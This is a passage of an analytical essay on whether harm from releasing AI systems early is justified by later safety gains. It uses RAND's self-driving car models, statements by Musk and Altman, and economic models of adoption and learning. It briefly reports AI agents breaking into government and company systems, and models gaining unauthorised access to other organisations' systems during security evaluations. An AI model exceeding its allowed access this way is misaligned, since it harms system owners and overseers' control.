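# Accepting Harm from AI Deployment Now for the Sake of Safer Systems Later

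## The argument and its five premises

Companies often release AI systems to the public before they work reliably, and some people are harmed as a result. One defence of the practice is that this harm is worth accepting now because it leads to safer systems later. On this view, real use exposes failures that testing would have missed, engineers repair them, and later versions do far less damage than if everyone had waited. Policy analysts have discussed the idea for self-driving cars for more than ten years, and AI companies now apply it to the general-purpose models behind chatbots and software agents.

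People who publicly defend an early release usually combine this argument with others, some of which have nothing to do with learning. Two prominent defences, one from Tesla and one from OpenAI, show how easily the different reasons get mixed.

### Tesla in 2016, OpenAI in 2026

Elon Musk, the head of the electric car maker Tesla, published "Master Plan, Part Deux" on the company's blog on 20 July 2016. IPWatchdog's *The new Elon Musk master plan for Tesla reeks of overconfidence* (2016) lists more autonomy for the cars as one of the plan's four parts. Tesla was already selling Autopilot, which steers and brakes while the driver supervises. Musk wrote the plan after the first death in a Tesla with Autopilot switched on, as road.cc noted that week. Nextgov's *Two Big Questions for Elon Musk* (2016) reproduces the passage in which he explained why Tesla would not wait. He wrote that partial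 autonomy, "when used correctly", was "already significantly safer than a person driving by themselves", so it would be "morally reprehensible" to delay it because of fear of bad press or a calculation of legal liability.

That is a claim about the cars of 2016. Musk called it the most important reason, which allows for other reasons, but anyone who accepts it can justify deployment without appealing to lessons learned or better cars later.

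In early October 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Politico's newsletter Decoded that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's agency. Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman says AI benefits warrant accepting some risks* (2026) reports that he rejected a trade in which the world gets no major hacks, misuse or scams but a single lab holds the technology and hands out its benefits. He expected people to do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, quotes him as willing to accept "bounded risks", the kind that people understand, but not a catastrophic one. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'*, adds that he supported tough regulation in some areas and a cooperative slowdown at the frontier.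 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that by the end of November he wanted laboratories to agree on safeguards before each step up in capability. In October, however, Altman justified accepting the bad things by pointing to access and its benefits, not to safer systems later.

Altman explained OpenAI's strategy at the New York Times's DealBook Summit on 18 November. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：必须平衡AI安全与发展，没法让所有人满意* (2026), a Chinese report of the newspaper's account, he described it as iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of somewhat more capable models and using what OpenAI learns from each to make the next safer. OpenAI has also put this into a written policy. Altman argued that contact with reality is the only known way to make the technology safe. By then, OpenAI's agents had broken into government systems and those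 of several companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman counted these episodes as lessons along the way.

So only the last of the three statements is clearly the argument from learning. An earlier source states it more clearly. In RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), Nidhi Kalra, a researcher at the American policy institute, asked what standard a self-driving car should meet before it goes on the road. Perfection may be unattainable, and waiting for it keeps bad human drivers at the wheel. Kalra thought it sensible to allow cars once they are safer than the average driver. She also described a "not quite there" standard, which would allow cars earlier, while they are still slightly worse than the average driver. This would cause more crashes at first, but it might save more lives overall if developers used the early period to improve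 the cars faster than they otherwise could. Kalra raised this as a possibility and included a warning, and RAND later estimated the harm from waiting.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises.

1. Deploying the system now causes harm that waiting would avoid.
2. Deployment yields lessons that developers cannot get otherwise, or can get only much later.
3. Those lessons make later systems much safer.
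4. The later gain outweighs the harm, allowing for its probability, its date and what would have happened anyway.
5. It is permissible to impose the harm on the people who bear it.

The argument needs all five premises. Premise 1 is a concession to the critics, but without it there is nothing to justify. Premises 2 and 3 need not both hold, because a failure may come to light only in public use and every attempt to fix it may still fail. Premise 5 does not follow from premise 4. Kalra observed that people accept a real risk of death whenever they get into a car, because they think the trip is worth it. But they take that risk for their own benefit, whereas a pedestrian hit by an experimental car has not agreed to any such trade-off, however many lives the lessons from the crash later save.

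*Deployment harm* is injury or loss that occurs because a system is in use now and that waiting would have avoided. Measuring it requires a *baseline*, meaning what would have happened without the deployment, including any harm the people or systems it replaces would have done. Kalra's baseline figures for American roads are about 30,000 deaths and more than 2 million injuries a year, or roughly one death for every 100 million miles. A count of crashes involving self-driving cars therefore shows very little unless one compares it with the crashes human drivers would have had on the same trips.

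*Learning by deployment* means finding out about failures and harms from real use by the public. *Lab learning* means finding out about them through testing, simulation or research, without public use. It includes tests on a closed track and outside experts probing a model before its release. The distinction is not perfectly clean, because a test can also harm third parties. Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions four incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anything Anthropic learned from these incidents came from testing, so they are poor evidence that the public had to use the models first.

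This affects how to read Altman's November remark. In the same week, 凤凰网 reports, OpenAI said it was bringing in independent researchers from METR, Apollo Research and other organisations to evaluate the safety of its models, which is a form of lab learning. Perhaps Altman meant that testing is useful but never sufficient. That claim is weaker, and much more plausible, than the claim that only release teaches anything. Premise 2 needs only the weaker claim, but a defender who relies on it has to do more than show that an incident taught somebody something. They have to point to particular lessons that testing would have missed or found much later.

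The last term to define is the *speed-up*, which is how much sooner a safer system arrives because of deploying now. People leave it out of the calculation more often than any other term. If the safer system would have arrived two years later anyway, early deployment deserves credit for only two years of its benefits. The speed-up can also be negative. Kalra warned that the public backlash after an inevitable crash might stop the industry altogether. Three years later, car executives feared that driverless cars deployed too early would crash, anger politicians and regulators, damage public trust and set the field back by years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla has a huge incentive to deploy self-driving tech* (2019).

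### Two arguments that need no lessons

Musk argues something different in his passage, that the system is already better than what it replaces. If that is true, deploying it reduces total harm from the first day, and premise 1 fails for the population as a whole. His argument doesn't depend on premises 2 and 3, because the case for release would hold even if the system stayed unchanged for twenty years. Altman made a similar argument in October, but he considered more than safety. He compared a world with broad access to AI, scams included, with a world that has neither the access nor the scams.

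Another common reason for deploying is that a rival will deploy anyway. This changes the baseline for judging harm, because if a competitor is about to release a similar system, holding one's own back prevents little or none. The same reasoning is applied to countries. Reuters reports that President Trump largely dismissed calls for new restrictions, arguing that they would make it harder for American companies to compete with China. Sam Altman sounded less comfortable with this reasoning at the DealBook Summit. Asked whether Anthropic's approach was safe, he said that he did not know, and that Anthropic did not really know what OpenAI was doing either. *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026) quotes him as calling the "race dynamic in the fog of war" a bad thing and asking for more caution.

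The rival argument conflicts with the argument from learning, which is easy to miss because the same people often use both. If the rival will release a similar system next month, both the harm and the lessons are coming anyway, so premise 2 loses most of its force along with premise 1. A company can avoid this problem if it has reason to think that the rival would keep its findings secret, or would look for fewer failures and repair less. That may be true in a given case, but it is a claim about the rival's conduct and needs its own evidence.

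### Three cases

Suppose a fleet of self-driving cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver covers 10 billion miles a year. At one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 100 deaths over that distance, and the cars would cause about 90. Each year of delay would therefore result in about ten more deaths, which is enough to justify release even if the cars never improve.

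Some of the ninety people killed would have been safe with a human at the wheel, so the question in premise 5 still applies, on a smaller scale. The average driver may also be the wrong baseline. If the people who buy the car are careful drivers who would have caused only 80 deaths over those miles, the "safer" car kills ten more people than they would have. Musk's qualification, "when used correctly", raises a similar problem with the car's own death count, which depends on how people actually use it.

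It is also hard to know that the car is 10% safer in the first place. Kalra calculated that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death to prove, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night would need more than 12 years for that, and 10,000 cars about six weeks. By a similar calculation, establishing a 10% advantage from deaths alone would take more than 20 billion miles, which is over two years of driving for the imaginary fleet. Injuries are far more frequent and would give an earlier answer, provided they rise and fall with deaths. Kalra concluded that widespread deployment would be the true test. Such a test would show whether the car is safe, but the argument from learning also requires that engineers learn from its use how to make it safer.

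Now suppose the car is 10% more dangerous than the average driver but is expected to improve. Over the same 10 billion miles, it kills 110 people a year where human drivers would have killed 100, so nobody can defend it by its present safety. But if five years of public use produce a version that kills only 50 a year, and lab learning alone would have taken seven years to produce the same version, then public use gives a speed-up of two years.

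| Period | Deaths a year if the car goes out now | Deaths a year if everyone waits |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 5 | 110 | 100 |
| Years 6 and 7 | 50 | 100 |
| From year 8 | 50 | 50 |

Early deployment causes 50 additional deaths in the first five years and saves 100 lives in the next two. On these invented figures the argument succeeds, at least as far as premise 4. But the result depends almost entirely on the middle row, which covers the two years by which early deployment speeds up the arrival of the better car. A one-year speed-up would save 50 lives, which only offsets the harm, and a six-month speed-up would save 25, which leaves a net loss. The lives that the better car saves from year 8 onwards may run into the thousands, but they don't affect the comparison because waiting saves them too. A defender therefore can't justify early deployment by citing the enormous long-run benefit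 of safe self-driving cars. If a backlash delays the better car instead, early deployment causes a net loss of life, however likely the improvement was.

The rival argument also applies to this car. If another company is about to put an equally dangerous car on the same roads, to carry the same passengers, the ten additional deaths a year no longer count against the first company's decision. But the first company also can't count the speed-up as a benefit of its decision if the other company's crashes would have taught the industry the same things.

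A chatbot is harder to assess because it has no clear human equivalent, and so no baseline like deaths per 100 million miles. One person who asks it about a rash might otherwise have seen a doctor, searched the web or done nothing. A swindler uses it to write letters that he would have written anyway, only more slowly. Each use has its own baseline, and most of those baselines are unknown. The claim that the system is already better than what it replaces therefore cannot take the form that Musk gave it. It becomes a judgement about the overall balance of good and bad uses, like Altman's "orders of magnitude", for which he cited no measurement in these remarks. He may be right, but someone who doubted him would have no obvious way to check.

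Because of that uncertainty, more depends on the argument from learning, which also becomes harder to test. Without a baseline, it is difficult to tell how much harm one concedes by accepting premise 1, or whether the next model is safer than the last in the sense premise 3 requires, especially if it is also more capable. People who have never used a chatbot can also be harmed, for example when an AI agent breaks into a computer system they own.

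## The estimate of lives lost by waiting for better self-driving cars

The most cited attempt to quantify the argument is RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, which Kalra wrote with RAND policy researcher David Groves and which was published in November 2017. It compares three rules for when Americans may buy highly automated cars: once the cars are 10%, 75% or 90% safer than the average human driver. In the long term, neither of the stricter rules ever led to fewer deaths than the 10% rule. At best the totals were about the same, and at worst waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

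All three rules require cars to be safer than human drivers before release. The study therefore can't be used to justify releasing a car that drives worse than a person, which is the case that depends most on the argument from learning.

### How the model works

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) lists six inputs the user must supply. Some concern traffic in general: how fast driving would grow without automated cars, how the safety of ordinary cars changes, and how much extra travel automated cars cause. The rest concern the automated cars: when and how widely they spread, how safe they are at first and in later years, and whether owners can upgrade cars they already own.

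The model then calculates each year's deaths with and without automated cars. Deaths equal the miles driven times the death rate per mile, with separate rates for automated and human-driven miles in the future that has automated cars. If total travel stays the same, the fraction of deaths avoided is the automated cars' share of the miles multiplied by their safety advantage. For example, automated cars that cover 30% of miles and are 50% safer avoid 15% of deaths, or 5,250 in a year that would otherwise have had 35,000.

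The result also depends on the other inputs. If ordinary cars become safer too, automated cars have less of an advantage. Extra travel adds deaths, so a car that is 10% safer per mile saves no lives if its owner drives about 11% further. A car sold in the first year and never upgraded stays as dangerous as when it was sold, even as newer models improve.

Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios with different trends for automated and ordinary cars. According to Gizmodo's *We Need To Be Okay With Self-Driving Cars That Crash, Researchers Say*, the early release saved thousands of lives after 15 years and hundreds of thousands after 30. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes the report's more exact statement that the 10% rule did better in "nearly all conditions" in the short term and in every combination of conditions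 in the long term. Judging from the inputs, waiting could save more lives for a while if, for example, early buyers drove a good deal more or owned cars that nobody could upgrade.

Groves told Gizmodo that they could not find a scenario in which waiting for perfection was the smart way to save lives. Much of the agreement among the scenarios follows from how they set up the comparison. If the car is safer than a human driver on the day of its release, almost every mile it takes over saves lives immediately. If use also speeds up improvement, waiting can hardly ever save more lives. Scenarios that share these features are not 500 separate pieces of evidence, and counting them doesn't show how likely any of them is.

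### The 2020 and 2040 releases

One pair of scenarios appears in detail in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| On sale from | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than a driver | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% safer by | 2035 | 2040 |
| 80% of American miles by | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

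RAND assumes that buyers would adopt a nearly perfect self-driving car faster than a car introduced earlier, so the later car takes 30 years to reach 80% of miles driven, compared with 40 for the earlier one. The later car still saves 520,000 fewer lives than the earlier one.

Simple arithmetic shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the cars' share of miles rises in a straight line to 80% and stays there, the early car's advantage rises evenly from 10% to 90% between 2020 and 2035, and every car on the road gets the latest improvements. RAND's own curves may not be straight, but on these assumptions the early release saves 1.94 times as many lives as the late one, compared with 1.90 times in RAND's published totals. Matching the totals themselves requires assuming that about 53,000 people would die on the roads each year without automated cars, well above the roughly 37,000 who died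 in 2016. RAND does assume that growing travel leads to more deaths. The totals therefore depend partly on a guess about how much Americans will drive in the 2060s, though the ratio between the two policies mostly doesn't.

By the same arithmetic, less than a third of the gap arises before 2040, while only the early car is on sale. The rest arises later, when the two cars are equally safe but far more people have the early one. In 2050, the early car covers 60% of miles and prevents 54% of deaths, while the late car, ten years after its release, covers 27% of miles and prevents 24%. Drivers replace their cars slowly, so a twenty-year head start still reduces deaths decades later.

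Learning by deployment accounts for surprisingly few of the estimated lives lost by waiting. In the published pair of scenarios, the nearly perfect car arrives in 2035 if the public has been using the earlier version and in 2040 if it hasn't. If it arrived in 2040 in both cases, with the early car improving evenly until then, the estimate would fall by only about 5%, or roughly 25,000 of 520,000 lives. Nearly all of the loss occurs because the early car is safer than a driver from the start and begins to spread sooner. This explanation is closer to Musk's 2016 argument than to the argument from learning.

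The early car's advantage depends heavily on its getting safer over time, whatever causes the improvement. If it stayed just 10% safer for fifty years, it would save only about 130,000 lives by 2070, far fewer than the late car. Kalra and Groves assumed this improvement when they built the model, and their documentation states that the model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or get safer. RAND's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Scenario Explorer* (2017), an online version in which readers choose their own figures, describes these forces as "deeply uncertain". Other people who use the numbers tend to leave out this caution. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, for instance, attributes to RAND the finding that releasing cars 10% safer than a human driver could avert about 600,000 deaths over 35 years, but does not mention the assumed spread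 and improvement behind the figure.

### Improvement without wide release

Kalra and Groves found that waiting would lead to few or no additional deaths if the cars could improve quickly without widespread deployment. They called this implausible because machine learning relies on large amounts of varied driving, and developers in 2017 had only small test fleets. Simulators could help, but Kalra told Gizmodo that one would have to be "really optimistic" to expect them to lead to perfection.

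The case for "implausible" looks weaker now. *Building Trust Through Transparency* (Fung, Kilander and Shannon, 2026) reports that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, claims 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers for its ride-hailing service. The service carries the public, so its record doesn't show that lab learning is enough, and the figure doesn't measure deaths. Still, Waymo reached a figure close to RAND's strictest rule by running its own service, without first selling millions of people a car that drove only slightly better than they did.

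In RAND's early scenario, by contrast, consumers could buy such a car in 2020. None was on sale that year, and many developers missed similar dates. If both releases are delayed by ten years, the early one saves perhaps 720,000 lives by 2070 instead of 1.1 million, but keeps most of its lead over the later one. If only the early release is delayed, to 2030, and the nearly perfect car still arrives in 2040 under either policy, the lead falls below 200,000 lives.

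### Buyers, backlash and measurement

The benefit of releasing RAND's car early also depends on people buying it. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked a representative sample of Americans how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in it. Only 11% would accept one that was 10% safer. The median respondent also thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. RAND assumed that most consumers would be sceptical at first, so the survey doesn't refute the scenario. But if buyers wait until the car is nearly perfect, an early release loses the head start that produces most of its advantage, as well as the miles of driving that were supposed to improve the car.

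The public backlash that Kalra feared could do more damage. In Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says*, Groves imagines the technology "on ice for 20 years". None of the model's six inputs covers this, but the straight-line arithmetic can. If a crash in 2025 took the cars off the road until 2045, when nearly perfect ones returned, the early policy would save about 400,000 lives by 2070, fewer than the late release. Early release would still be expected to save more lives unless the chance of such a freeze was above roughly three in four. That threshold rests on an assumption that favors waiting, which is that nearly perfect cars run no such risk.

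Kalra and Groves recommend a milder policy than their results suggest. In a passage quoted by Canadian Underwriter, they concede that the 10% rule may be too permissive given what society expects of machines, and suggest that "a middle ground" may save the most lives. They also start their case for early release "from a utilitarian standpoint", in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Rand's AV Study* (2017), and count how many people die without considering who they are.

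Any such rule is also hard to apply. Kalra and Groves acknowledged that no accepted method existed for telling whether a car was safer than a human driver, let alone 10% safer. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) shows that the comparison can easily mislead even with plenty of data. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile differs about fivefold between the safest type of road and the most dangerous, so a fleet that stays on easy roads looks excellent beside the state average. The paper also imagines a fleet with 10% fewer deaths than ordinary traffic, only because its cars have automatic emergency braking and many older cars don't. The computer driver makes these cars more dangerous than they would be with a human driver, but the braking prevents more deaths than the computer adds. A regulator who enforced RAND's 10% rule in good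 faith could therefore approve a car that drives worse than a person would in the same vehicle.

Koopman and Widen see another problem with calculations that use a single death rate. If every car has the same computer driver, one defective software update can cause a cluster of severe crashes before anyone withdraws it. Transport Topics reports that the RAND model also left out hacking.

RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, a start-up developing autonomous vehicles, and had earlier been a principal engineer on Google's driverless car project. RAND stated that neither the spouse nor these companies influenced the report, and that it paid for the research from supporters' gifts and its own income. According to RAND's *Safe Enough*, Uber's self-driving unit also asked RAND in the summer of 2017 to study how to measure the safety of automated vehicles. These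 ties don't make the arithmetic wrong, and anyone can check it. If they matter at all, they matter for the report's judgements, such as the judgement that rapid improvement without wide deployment was implausible.

### A car that starts out worse than a driver

The three rules leave out the harder case, Kalra's 2016 "not quite there" standard. Kalra presented it to Congress in February 2017 (*Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*) and added in May that some policymakers might choose it (*Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*). RAND's method is easy to extend to a car that meets this standard.

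This example assumes Kalra's round figures of 3 trillion miles a year and 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles, which give 33,600 deaths a year, and holds both constant. In the example, automated cars' share of all miles rises by two percentage points a year, the average pace in RAND's early scenario. The cars start 10% more dangerous than the average driver and improve by one percentage point a year, about a fifth of the pace RAND assumed. Every automated car on the road gets each improvement.

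| Year | Share of miles | Compared with a driver | Deaths per year, compared with no automated cars | Total since release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 5% worse | 168 more | 560 more |
| 10 | 20% | Equal | No difference | 1,120 more |
| 15 | 30% | 5% better | 504 fewer | No difference |
| 20 | 40% | 10% better | 1,344 fewer | 4,480 fewer |

Cumulative deaths break even in year 15, which is 1.5 times as long as the car takes to become as safe as a human driver. This ratio holds for any steady rate of improvement, provided the fleet grows steadily from zero. At RAND's pace, deaths would break even before the end of year three, after peaking at about 40 extra deaths. At half a point a year, they would break even in year 30. If the car matches a human driver's safety in year 10 and then stops improving, the 1,120 extra deaths are never offset.

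Upgrades matter about as much as the pace. If every car stays on the road with the safety level it had when new, the total number of extra deaths peaks at about 4,500 in year 20 and doesn't return to zero until year 30. In practice, owners would scrap some of the early cars, which would make the break-even date earlier.

These dates compare early release with a future that has no automated cars. A developer could also wait to release the car until it is as safe as a human driver. Suppose lab learning achieves this in year 10 as well, so that deployment has taught nothing of value, and the car then spreads and improves at the same pace as before. Early release still overtakes this policy in about year 16, only because its cars already cover a fifth of all miles by year 10.

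But a company can get the head start without the deaths. In her February testimony, Kalra described Tesla's "shadow" mode, in which a person drives while the software makes decisions that the car doesn't carry out, and engineers compare those decisions with the driver's. A company that sold its cars this way and switched the automation on in year 10 would have the same fleet by then, and 1,120 fewer people would have died. Kalra noted that the method was unproven, might be expensive, and might not be open to developers without ordinary cars already on the road. Where it is available, letting the software drive earlier is justified only by what engineers would learn that shadow mode can't teach them. If those extra lessons put the car one year ahead of one developed in shadow mode, and kept it there, the lives saved would make up for the early deaths by about year 21.

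## Whether the lessons can only be learned by deploying

Premise 2 assumes that methods such as shadow mode leave out too much or take too long. Sam Altman held that view before his DealBook remarks. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) quotes an interview in which he said of AI's risks that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

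Two economic models of this choice lead to opposite advice. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman recommend adopting AI slowly, while Joshua Gans argues that faster adoption may be the more careful course. In both models, a planner acting for society doesn't know whether AI is harmful, and grows more confident that it is safe the longer no harm appears. The models differ mainly in where this information comes from.

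### If time alone reveals the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) imagine an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses in many sectors, which they call a disaster. If that happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, and people find out simply by waiting.

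Let p be the probability that a disaster is coming, and a the yearly rate at which it would arrive if one is coming. By Bayes's rule, p falls at the rate a × p × (1 − p) while no disaster occurs. In the 2023 working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman start with p at 20% and a at 5%, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, p is about 8%, and after 40 it is about 3%.

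A sector should switch once its gain this year exceeds the loss it can expect from getting stuck. Write O and N for its yearly output with the old and the new technology, h for the damage that each unit of new output does after a disaster, k for the chance that the sector can't switch back, r for the discount rate, and g for the growth rate of each technology. If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, the condition is:

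N − O > p × a × k × [ O/(r − g_O) + (h − 1)N/(r − g_N) ]

The bracket is the present value of everything a stuck sector loses, which is the old output it could have gone back to plus damage in excess of its output every year from then on. As p falls and N grows relative to O, more sectors meet the condition, starting with those where h is smallest. Adoption is therefore gradual and typically speeds up later.

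In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, full adoption takes about 40 years if N grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8%, even though N pulls ahead sooner at the higher rate. One reason is that damage in this model grows with the technology's capability, so the present value of a permanent loss rises steeply as r − g_N approaches zero. With r at 4%, a permanent loss that starts at one dollar a year has a present value of 71 dollars at the lower growth rate and 500 dollars at the higher one. The other reason is that delay gives up relatively little when growth is that fast, because most of the technology's value lies far in the future. Solving their condition year by year shows that the faster technology still starts to spread earlier, in about year 9 compared with year 18, and falls behind the slower one only after about year 22.

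The growth result is more fragile than the general advice to go slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman's appendices show that it reverses if the damage is a fixed amount or is smaller than the output that comes with it. The 40 and 60 years also depend on guesses about p, a and k, and on the assumption that the new technology is initially no better than the old one, which leaves early adopters with almost nothing to gain.

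The way people learn in this model matters most for premise 2. The timing of the disaster is the same whether every sector uses the new technology or none does, so society loses no information by holding back. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a simplification, and defend it by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. They concede that in practice people may learn more from early adoption, which may also increase the risk.

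### If only use reveals the danger

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that harm comes to light only when people use the technology. The model, which Gans set out in full in a January 2024 draft, has two periods. In each, a planner chooses what share of the economy uses AI. Full use brings a benefit b and, if AI is harmful, also does damage d. Because d is greater than b, the planner would never choose full use knowing that AI is harmful. The prior probability that AI is harmful is μ, and the discount factor δ is the weight of the second period relative to the first. If AI is harmful, the chance of detecting the harm equals the share of the economy that uses AI in the first period, so full use is certain to reveal the harm and zero use cannot reveal it.

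Suppose b = 1, d = 10 and δ = 0.9. If the planner can't learn anything, AI is worth using when b is greater than μd, that is, when μ is below 0.10.

Now suppose that the planner can learn, and can withdraw AI in the second period. Full use in the first period is worth b − μd on average. In the second, the planner withdraws AI if it has proved harmful and otherwise keeps it, which is worth (1 − μ)b before discounting. The plan as a whole is worthwhile if

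b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0, that is, if μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb)

With these figures the threshold is 1.9/10.9, or about 0.174. (The draft mistakenly has a minus sign in the denominator.) If μ is 0.15, society's expected loss is 0.5 in the first period and its expected gain is 0.765 in the second. So a planner who expects AI to do more harm than good should still deploy it to everyone, to find out whether it does. Partial use is never better in this case. Below a certain share of users, the absence of visible harm isn't reassuring enough to change the planner's mind, and above it the information from each additional user is worth more than the expected harm.

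The result changes if adoption is irreversible, so that whoever starts using AI in the first period has to continue in the second. For μ up to 0.10, and for somewhat higher values if enough people try AI, the planner extends it to everyone once a first period has passed without visible harm. A first-period share x is then worth

(x + δ)(b − μd) + δμ(d − b)x(1 − x)

The second term is the value of learning. Harm comes to light with probability μx, and the discovery spares the share 1 − x that hasn't adopted AI yet. If everyone has already adopted it, the discovery spares no one. Immediate full adoption is therefore best only if b − μd is at least δμ(d − b), that is, if μ is at most b/((1 + δ)d − δb), or about 0.055. As μ rises from there to 0.10, the best share to adopt AI immediately falls from 100% to 50%. At μ = 0.08, it is about 65%.

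When μ is above 0.10, the planner also has to compare the plan with never starting, which has an expected value of zero. Starting with between 40% and 50% of the economy remains worthwhile until μ reaches about 0.118, and beyond that the planner should not start. The draft puts this limit at 0.141, but the plan has a negative expected value between 0.118 and 0.141.

Gans summarises how first-period adoption differs between a planner who can learn and one who can't. A planner is optimistic if they expect AI to do more good than harm, which here means μ is below 0.10.

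| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Learning by deployment | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
| Lab learning | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

Acemoglu and Lensman's advice belongs in the bottom right-hand cell. The case for deploying in order to learn is strong only in the top left-hand cell, where the lessons can only be learned through use and the system can be withdrawn. In the example, "Faster if pessimistic" applies only when μ is between 0.10 and 0.118, so it is at most a narrow second case for deploying to learn.

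Gans's model also differs from the argument from learning, because its planner learns whether to withdraw AI, whereas a developer promises to repair it. Adding repair to the model would raise the threshold for reversible adoption only from 0.174 to 0.19, even if engineers could fix every harm in time for the second period. The weight given to the second period matters much more. If it counted nine times as much as the first, perhaps because a year of learning came before many years of use, the threshold without repair would be about 0.53. Whoever picks the discount factor in these models decides how much weight later benefits deserve, which is partly an ethical question.

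### The value of being able to stop

The reason for caution about irreversible adoption predates both models. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that someone who expects to learn more later should be less willing to take an irreversible step now than a comparison of average costs and benefits suggests. This holds even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Arrow and Fisher were thinking of natural areas, which people can preserve now and develop later but can't restore after building on them. Economists call the advantage of keeping both choices open "option value".

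Using Gans's figures, suppose that μ is 0.08, that adoption is irreversible, and that a laboratory will establish whether AI is safe before the second period. Adopting AI everywhere now is worth 0.38 on average, which is better than never adopting it. But waiting is worth 0.828, because the planner then adopts AI only if it is safe. If the planner learns nothing in the meantime, waiting is worth only 0.18, and adopting immediately is better.

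People probably learn both by deploying a technology and by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns both by scaling up a technology and as time passes, can't scale it down again, and cares too little about harm to others. The paper proves that a regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee by capping how far the firm may expand in each period and revising the cap as evidence comes in. It also points out that some side effects become visible only with time. A company can't learn about those effects sooner by releasing its product to more people.

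*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a business deciding whether to adopt AI in its own operations. A limited pilot lets the business learn while it keeps the option of waiting. The paper also repeats a warning from earlier research that a sequence of decisions contains a real option only if the downside is bounded and there is a genuine decision to make later. A developer who calls a release an experiment, but would not withdraw the product whatever happened, has no such option.

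In Gans's model, "reversible" describes only the technology. Withdrawing AI prevents further harm but doesn't undo the damage already done. Plaut (2025) makes this point in *Learning When Not to Learn* about machines that learn by trial and error. A self-driving car can't make up for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards, and Plaut concludes that such machines should prefer inaction when evidence is thin. Gans's planner, however, lets later gains offset early losses because it adds up benefits and harms across everyone, which leaves premise 5 open.

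### What a laboratory can find

For the reversible case, we can use Gans's model to calculate how good a laboratory would have to be at finding harm to make early deployment unnecessary. If μ is 0.15, deploying AI to everyone now is worth 0.265, and waiting one period is worth more than that if the laboratory has at least a 59% chance of finding harm that exists. If μ is 0.12, the laboratory needs a 79% chance, since less is at stake in the first period. If μ is 0.15 but the future counts nine times as much as the present, the required chance rises to 96%, because a mistake about safety then lasts much longer.

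These figures are biased towards deployment because they assume that full deployment always reveals the harm. In practice, it can also miss the harm. With μ at 0.15 and the original discount factor, full deployment is worse than never using AI if its chance of revealing the harm is below 78%.

Gans doesn't dismiss laboratory studies, which work well when the process under study behaves roughly the same inside and outside the laboratory, as it does for drugs, medical treatments and building materials. They work less well when harm depends on how people respond to AI and to one another. A study can measure how a chatbot changes one pupil's essay, but a school system in which every pupil has a chatbot and teachers have changed how they set and mark work is much harder to study. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, lists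 misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use.

That list is plausible, but it covers only some of the harms people fear from AI. Whether a model can write working attack code or give useful instructions for making a weapon depends largely on the model itself, so developers can investigate it before release through red-teaming, in which they hire experts to look for weaknesses. Testers may still misjudge how many people would misuse the model and how well defences would work. But they can find a dangerous ability without waiting for someone to use it against the public, so premise 2 looks much weaker for these harms.

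People also learn little about rare disasters from real use. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) observes that when harms are "lumpy and extreme", as with a pandemic or a market crash, people grow more and more optimistic as long as no disaster happens. Some of that optimism is justified, but a year without disaster is only weak evidence about something that would happen once in fifty years, and clear evidence would come only when the disaster happened.

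### How small a deployment is enough

Some lessons require real users, but not necessarily a release to everyone. Gans assumes that the chance of detecting harm equals the share of the economy that uses AI, so a trial on 1% of the economy has only a 1% chance of detecting any harm. That assumption, more than any other, makes the model favour full release.

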